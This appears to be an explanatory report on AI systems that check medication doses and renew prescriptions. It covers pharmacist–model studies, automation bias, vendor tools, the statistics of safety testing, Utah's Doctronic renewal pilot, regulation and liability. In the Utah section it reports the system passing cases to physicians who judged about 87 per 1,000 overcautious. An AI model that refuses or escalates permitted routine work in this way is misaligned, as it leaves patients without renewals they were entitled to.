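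If the reviewer missed 10% of the errors in the text but 60% of the omissions, the overall miss rate for that mix of errors would be about 48%, and 2.4% of orders would get through with an error. These miss rates are invented, and NOHARM covers much more than medicines, but the missed reaction to heparin is an omission of this kind.

Automatic fact-checking has the same limit. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* describes VeriFact, a Stanford system that compares statements in a model-written document with the patient's record. It could catch an invented allergy, but because it starts from the document's statements, it is much less suited to finding an allergy the document leaves out. VeriFact also uses language models as judges, so it may share some weaknesses of the model that wrote the document.

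### Pharmacists with and without a model

The most direct test of this arrangement for medicines comes from Singapore. For *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors. An expert panel judged that 29 of these could cause serious harm. The cases were complicated, with a median of 13 medication orders each.

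Six pharmacists from two hospitals took part, four of them with two to five years of experience. Each had 90 minutes to review seven or eight cases without the model, and the same time to review a new set with the model's review attached. The two rounds were in random order, at least a day apart. To get credit for catching an error, a pharmacist had to identify the drug and the problem and propose an acceptable action that created no significant new risk.

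The team first compared five models, all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and Gemini Flash the least, at 16%. Retrieval from the hospital's drug guides helped the other four models but not Claude, which scored 51% without it and 49% with it. The pharmacists therefore used Claude without retrieval.

| | All errors | Serious errors | Reported problems that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
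| Pharmacist alone | 46% | about 44% | 52% |
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% | 57% |

The pharmacists with the model did best in every column. They caught 1.5 times as large a share of the serious errors as pharmacists alone, which is where the 44% comes from. Across all 29 serious errors, that would be about 19 caught instead of 13.

But the study was too small to establish this. The differences in overall accuracy between the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), meaning that gaps at least this large would arise about 38% of the time if the arms were equally good. The errors in the test also came from reports of mistakes that pharmacists had caught in practice, so the test left out mistakes that go unnoticed.

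The scores also give a rough idea of how independent the two readers were. If the model and the pharmacist had missed errors independently, and the pharmacist had kept everything the model got right, together they would have found:

1 − (0.49 × 0.54) ≈ 74%

They found 61% of the errors. Perhaps the same errors were hard for both the pharmacists and the model, or the pharmacists rejected some correct warnings, or they searched less carefully once they had a list in front of them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

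The result for doses is more worrying. Pharmacists working alone caught 52% of the errors in dose, frequency or duration, but only 43% with the model's help, and this was the only category in which they did worse with it. There were so few cases that the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it would mean that the model's review led pharmacists to miss errors they would otherwise have caught, because two independent readers should find at least as many errors as one. Ong and colleagues suggest that Claude had not learned the latest or most local dosing guidelines, and they compare the drop to one in a study where wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

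The study therefore modestly supports pairing a pharmacist with a model, but only weakly supports doing so to catch wrong doses. It would be easy to repeat the study with a 2026 model, adding dosing software as a fourth arm.

### How wrong advice affects a reviewer

People who use automated advice tend to rely on it too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. A related problem is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A pharmacist given a draft dose of 50 mg twice a day may check whether it looks reasonable instead of working out the dose from scratch.

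NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each received six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it, and those given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

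These physicians had more training than most chatbot users, and they could choose whether to consult the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents it as an open question whether trained physicians are vulnerable to this bias when they use a model by choice. The trial suggests that they are. But the comparison group received error-free advice instead of no advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping that group. The composite diagnostic score also doesn't show how often a reviewer misses a model's wrong dose, which is the number needed for the arithmetic.

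Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of diagnostic cases. Those physicians did not score significantly better than the ones with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. A hospital still needs someone to reject the model's advice when it is wrong, even though the human may have been the weak part in these cases, as believers in current models often argue from such results. These experiments suggest that doctors are not very good at deciding when to follow a model.

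Seugling reports that a late-2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a doctor who has not thought of a patient's earlier heparin might ask a model for the right dose of enoxaparin for a 50 kg woman with weak kidneys. The question assumes that she can have the drug. The model answers it correctly, and the doctor takes the confident reply as confirmation of the whole plan. The model has now repeated the doctor's omission, and neither is likely to correct it.

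The pharmacist could write down a dose and any contraindications before opening the model's draft, and then compare the two. This protects against anchoring, and any disagreement shows where to look. Comparing them would also help measure how often each catches the other's mistakes. It does nothing about facts missing from the record they both read, so someone should also ask the patient whether she has ever reacted badly to an injection for clots.

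Assigning responsibility doesn't make a check more effective, so it won't reduce the 30 wrong orders in 1,000 to five. The US Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 policy holds physicians responsible for harm that results from their use of AI, but *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points to growing evidence that physicians often fail to recognize errors in AI-generated medical information.

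### A dangerous dose from a tool that cites its sources

Citations should make checking easier, because a doctor can open the source and compare it with the answer. OpenEvidence is the best-known clinical tool that cites its sources, and the company says almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it.

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the tool's medication errors, as the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy describes. One error was a dangerously high dose for a heart medicine. Another was a misreading of research that did not apply to the question, which was about managing a miscarriage. These examples can't show how often such errors happen. In the antibiotic study by Hambrick and colleagues, the same tool was the most accurate of six chatbots, but its answers can still need checking against a second source.

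The two mistakes call for different checks. A pharmacist can catch a dangerously high dose by looking the drug up elsewhere, without reading the citations. Misapplied research is harder to catch, because the paper may be real and the summary accurate. The reader has to compare the patients in the paper with the patient in the clinic, which takes longer than confirming a link works. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources", and a second resource is a better check if it doesn't draw on the same search.

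On September 8, 2026, the day the university published its account, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, the first perfect score on that exam, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). The company also released three new models for clinicians. Bergsbaken's team must have tested earlier models, so the new ones may not repeat these errors. A hospital could check by asking them the same questions, which would be more informative about doses than the exam score.

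### A vendor's test of its own dose checker

In late October 2026, Doximity released research comparing DoseCheck, its new dose verification tool, with general-purpose AI models. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that DoseCheck did better and that the company described the general models as rife with errors, some of them dangerous. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) describes reliability as a major part of how the company positions itself against competitors.

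The vendor was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Before relying on the study, a hospital should know who chose the questions, who did the blind marking, and whether the general models could look anything up. If those models had to answer from memory, the comparison mostly shows that looking up a dose is better than remembering it. That would support dividing the work, but any hospital could get the same benefit by connecting a general model to a drug database.

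Independent comparisons have had mixed results. Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on three medical benchmarks. The result makes it unwise to assume that a specialized product is safer, but it doesn't contradict the claim about doses, because neither tool is Doximity's and the first benchmark was 500 MedQA questions.

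Doximity Ask came first on NOHARM. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed the score and told Fortune that a rigorous study would not let an AI system ask for a re-test. The two companies are not neutral about each other, since they had been suing each other until they settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

Doximity's design is more persuasive than its comparison. When a doctor's question names a drug, the assistant displays a reviewed summary of its dosing, including adjustments for weak kidneys, before the AI's answer. Writing for the company in *Drug Questions in Ask Now Return a Peer-Reviewed Monograph*, Blau (2026) says the information comes from FDA labelling and the primary literature. Seeing the official dose first should make the doctor less likely to anchor on the model's. It will help less with the woman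 who has had a reaction to heparin. A tool that only verifies doses could approve 50 mg of enoxaparin once a day for her because the dose is right, without checking whether she should take the drug at all.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

One objection to these checks is that a hospital saves no time by paying for a model if a pharmacist has to redo its work, and this is partly right. Goh and colleagues found that physicians spent a median of 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ong and colleagues gave pharmacists the same 90 minutes with or without the model, so any benefit in their study was in errors found rather than time saved.

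The time a check takes depends on what the model finds. If it reports a reaction to heparin and links to the letter, the pharmacist can confirm that in seconds, even if locating the letter in a long record would have taken ten minutes. Confirming that there was no such reaction means searching the record again, so models save more time when they find a problem than when they find none. The software's calculation needs almost no checking, provided that someone confirms the age, weight and creatinine used in it.

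Ong and colleagues also suggest that in hospitals with too few pharmacists, the model could screen every order and the pharmacist could review only the ones it flagged. This would save time, but no pharmacist would check the orders where the model missed an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 52% of the serious errors on its own, so about 14 of the 29 would have reached patients without a pharmacist seeing them. A newer model might miss far fewer, but the hospital would need pharmacists to review a random sample of the unflagged orders to estimate how many.

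If no pharmacist would otherwise review the orders, catching half of the serious errors is much better than catching none. But the same arrangement could make patients less safe in a hospital where pharmacists already review every order.

A hospital can also decide which orders deserve a full review. A wrong dose of a mild skin cream rarely does enough harm to justify a pharmacist's time, but a wrong dose of enoxaparin can do enough to justify far more than 100 reviews. Supporters of checks should accept that the model may save very little time on drugs like enoxaparin, where its main value is as an extra check, and that the time savings have to come from safer drugs.

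### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals already have software that warns about doses and interactions, but Ong and colleagues note that doctors ignore or override as many as 95% of its alerts. They also cite an analysis of 68 trials in which decision support improved physicians' prescribing behaviour by only 4.4%. Anyone who proposes more checks has to explain why the new ones would do better.

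The override rate alone doesn't show that alerts fail, because many of them are irrelevant to the patient. Suppose software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 20 would prevent serious harm, and doctors act on 50, an override rate of 95%. Those 50 would include all 20 important alerts if doctors recognized them, but only about one if doctors chose at random.

But irrelevant alerts make the second case more likely, and a model could easily add to them. In the Singapore study, only 35% of the problems that Claude reported on its own were real. It gave about 3.3 warnings per patient, of which 2.2 were false. When a pharmacist filtered the warnings, the false ones dropped to about one per patient. These patients had more than two planted errors each, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false on an ordinary ward, where there are fewer errors to find. Ong and colleagues did not compare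 the model with existing alert software, so it is unclear which would interrupt people more.

Clinicians also override good alerts, as the officers in the Nairobi trial did. Fewer false alarms would help, but probably wouldn't solve this.

A better design would stop an order until a pharmacist released it, but only if the dose was far above the label's maximum or the label ruled out the drug for the patient. Other alerts would go into a short list for the next review. The model could read the notes to add alerts and put the list in order, but it should not be able to remove a stop, because a single misreading could then cancel the check meant to catch it.

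Stops can also do harm, since a patient with a growing clot can't wait all night for a pharmacist. They must also allow for exceptions in the label, such as the one for an older reaction to heparin when no antibodies remain. The pharmacist would need to be able to lift the stop and record the antibody test result as the reason.

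## How much evidence a safety-critical decision requires

A hospital that adds such checks still has to decide whether the model and the checks together are safe enough. "Can it be trusted?" is too vague for a test to answer. A testable question names the decision, the patients, the highest acceptable rate of serious error and the people to compare the model with. For example:

*In patients over 75 with a clearance below 30 mL/min, does this version of the model, with our dosing software, propose a contraindicated drug or a dangerous dose in fewer than one order in 1,000, and no more often than our doctors do?*

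One in 1,000 is a reasonable starting limit, because Ashcroft and colleagues found that English hospital doctors ordered contraindicated drugs about that often. A hospital could choose a different limit for each drug.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sees no serious error in *n* orders. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

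(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. The same method gives the number of orders needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 when the tester does see errors:

- no serious errors: 3.0/n, or about 3,000 orders
- one serious error: 4.7/n, or about 4,700 orders
- two serious errors: 6.3/n, or about 6,300 orders

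The NHS researchers found one potentially severe failure in 277 medication reviews, a rate of about 0.4%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.7/277, or 1.7%. The more common two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.009% to 2%. In 10,000 reviews, the observed rate would mean 36 such failures, and the top of the two-sided interval would mean 200. The researchers chose about a third of these patients because they matched a known hazard, so the rate in ordinary patients may be lower.

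A good model can fail a test of this size. If its true rate of serious errors is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 orders without one. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. To give a good model a fair chance of passing, a hospital needs a larger test that allows a few errors.

The rule also holds only if the reviewer notices every serious error. A reviewer who catches only half of them must check 6,000 orders without finding one, rather than 3,000, to support the same conclusion.

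### What an average score hides

Suppose a model makes three serious errors in 3,000 orders, a rate of 0.1%. If all three are among the 150 orders for patients with a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min, the rate for those patients is 2%. Even if the model had made no errors in those 150 orders, the rule of three would show only that its rate was below 2%, with 95% confidence.

Age and the number of drugs a patient takes also matter. Dividing patients into two groups by age, number of drugs and kidney function gives eight combinations, and testing 3,000 orders for each would require 24,000 orders. Existing studies are much smaller. The Leipzig study of four chatbots included eight patients with severely reduced kidney function. A chatbot that made no serious error in eight such patients could still make one in almost a third of all patients with that condition.

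Testers can reduce the work by deliberately including more of the rare patients and then weighting each group by its share of the hospital's orders. If 5% of orders are for patients with weak kidneys, and the error rate is 2% for them and 0.05% for everyone else, the overall rate is:

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.05% ≈ 0.15%

The hospital should publish both figures, because the doctor treating the 80-year-old woman needs to know about the 2%. It should also choose the groups before the test, since with enough groups to pick from, some will look good or bad by chance.

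Testers should also weight errors by the harm they cause. Suppose a severe error counts 100 times as much as a mild one. Over 1,000 orders, a model with ten mild errors would score 10, and a model with nine mild errors and one severe error would score 109. The weight of 100 is a judgment others may reject, so testers should also report the number of errors at each level of harm, as the NHS researchers did.

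Missed dangers and false alarms need separate counts because overall accuracy can favor the worse model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are dangerous. A model that misses ten of them and raises no false alarms is 99% accurate, while one that catches all 20 but raises 40 false alarms is 96% accurate. For a drug like enoxaparin, the second model is almost certainly the better choice.

The hospital has to test the system again after any update, even if the model stays the same, because new instructions or a different threshold for calling a pharmacist can also change the error rate. It can easily rerun old cases with agreed answers, but it also needs new cases, because developers may have adjusted the system to do well on the old ones.

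### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has been testing a decision of this kind on real patients since January 2026. Doctronic, a US health company, runs an AI system that decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend certain rules for a limited time to gather evidence about AI products, set the terms in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

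The patient proves who she is and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription through Surescripts, a network that holds US pharmacy records. It then asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. It can approve the renewal or pass the case to a physician, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

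The agreement's list has 192 entries, mostly common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Enoxaparin is excluded because it is injected, but the list includes two anticoagulant tablets, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

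Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. It also includes ketorolac, a painkiller, without specifying tablets. The US label limits treatment with ketorolac tablets to five days, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

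### Why a renewal is easier than a first dose

When a patient asks for a renewal, someone has already done most of the seven steps. A doctor has chosen the drug and the dose, and the patient has taken it, perhaps for years, without serious trouble. That experience is good evidence that the dose suits her, and it doesn't exist for a patient starting a drug. The main question left is whether anything has changed.

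Utah treats starting a drug as riskier. In a separate pilot, Nolla Health is allowed to use AI to diagnose and treat mild acne, but only with creams and gels. At first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", such as pregnancy, across hundreds of cases. The test counts missed dangers separately from overall agreement, as a good test should, but the true miss rate could still be about 1% even after 300 cases with no misses.

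Even a renewal can involve a dosing decision, though. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the US label for apixaban halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day if at least two of these apply:

- age 80 or over
- weight of 60 kg or less
- creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

A woman who weighs 58 kg and turns 80 between renewals needs the lower dose, even though her bottle and pharmacy record look the same. Doctronic's system can't change the dose, so it has to detect the problem and call a physician. It has her age and can ask for her weight, but if her creatinine has risen instead, she may not know about it.

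In its May memorandum, the Office accepted that pharmacy records don't reliably include laboratory results, and that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their medical records rather than requiring them to. It argued mainly that ordinary renewals often have the same weakness. Covering doctors may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records.

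This is a fair comparison, but the doctor can open the patient's record when something looks odd, and the pharmacist's refill lasts 30 days or matches the last quantity supplied. The Office accepted part of the objection for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which also affects clotting. It proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory results on file, and a physician visit at about 90 days to recheck the kidneys. These safeguards would catch most of the apixaban problem. The Office's list of later changes to the agreement includes the two removed drugs and a new rule for ending the first phase, but not these safeguards.

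Refusing a renewal can also do harm, because a patient who stops apixaban may have a stroke. Supporters of the pilot therefore compare it with what happens when patients go without their medicines. The Office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year, and another that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Faster renewals can solve only part of the problem, since some patients can't afford the drug.

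### How much the reviews can show

The agreement has three phases, each with less physician review than the one before. The last column applies the rule of three to the number of patients, counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Physician review | What a clean result would show |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it reaches the pharmacy | Serious errors in fewer than 1.2% |
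| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | Serious errors in fewer than 0.3% |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Fewer than 0.1%, but only after 30,000 to 60,000 renewals |

The state has since made phase one stricter by requiring 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move on. Good results with antidepressants therefore can't qualify anticoagulants for phase two. But even after 250 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is still 1.2%. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no passing score or maximum rate of serious error.

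Fierce Healthcare describes phase two differently, with the company checking 10% of cases. That would be about 100 of the 1,000 patients, and finding no errors among them would show only that the error rate was below 3%.

The evidence at launch came from urgent care, which is a different task. Doctronic compared its system with physicians in 500 video visits, in a study co-written by both of its founders. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnoses in 81%. Urgent care usually involves a new complaint and often a short treatment, so agreement there is weak evidence that the system would notice a slow decline in someone's kidney function.

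The first five months of renewals are more relevant. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both give the state's percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out at roughly:

- 720 that the system recommended renewing, of which the first physician approved 655
- 280 that it passed to a physician, who considered 87 of these overcautious

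When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval by either one raises agreement from 91% to 97%, leaving about 22 of the 720 cases without approval. The second review could only raise the figure because it excluded the 655 cases the first physician had approved. A fair check would also send some of those to a second physician, because a missed danger is most likely to be among them.

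The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered, so if it did not collect a high creatinine result, the physician might not know about it either. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more convincing if the reviewers could see patients' full medical records.

The safety record is encouraging but short. About three months after launch, the state reported in the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents and that disagreements between the system and physicians carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. A physician was approving every renewal then, so the absence of incidents reflects the system and the physician together. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months.

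Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. That might help many patients, but it would also create a new version of the system, and some of the physicians' agreement with the old version would no longer count as evidence. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford is concerned that vendors may change a tool substantially after its adoption, with less scrutiny than at the start.

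Doctors' groups mostly object to the later phases. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked in April for an immediate suspension. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and said it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That answers the concern about phase one but not about phase three, when no physician would see most renewals.

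The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe for independent use. If the agreement rate is 97%, the disagreements in the other 3% of cases could be harmless or dangerous. The Federation of State Medical Boards said at a June meeting that its guidance covers AI that assists a clinician, not AI that acts alone (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The Utah board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

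In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

### What regulators require of a dosing tool

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Under US federal law, software that recommends a treatment can count as a medical device, but some tools that support health professionals are exempt. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

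A tool that shows a pharmacist the woman's creatinine, the formula, the clearance of 25 and the label's threshold of 30 could therefore qualify for the exemption, but one that displays "50 mg once a day" with no explanation probably could not. A chatbot that gives the dose directly to a patient could not qualify either, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals. The developer of a tool that qualifies doesn't have to show the FDA how often the tool is wrong. The exemption relies on the professional to catch errors, although pharmacists in the Singapore study caught fewer dosing errors with a model's help than without it.

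Doctronic's later phases don't fit this exemption well, because no professional would review most renewals before they reached the pharmacy. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves the state to decide how much evidence is enough.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that a professional can review. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, which means an outside body has to assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in class III if one could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that sets enoxaparin doses could belong in class III. The manufacturer has to supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product, but the regulation sets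 no maximum error rate. In the UK, the MHRA also generally treats software that calculates a patient's dose as a medical device.

### Who is liable for a wrong dose

A US doctor who follows a model's wrong dose can usually still face a malpractice claim, and the patient may also try to sue the developer. In Utah, a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription renewal, and the company must carry insurance against harm caused by the AI or show that it can cover the cost. The agreement does not limit patients' legal remedies.

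In May, however, the Office found that Doctronic had stated in its own terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

The named physician's position is less clear. The Office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the state won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if she relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient could still sue her, but the threat of losing her licence, a strong reason for doctors to check prescriptions, would be weaker. Mello considers the contract unclear about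 how far Doctronic itself would be accountable.

The European Union has put more of the responsibility on manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. A patient harmed by a wrong dose would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless.
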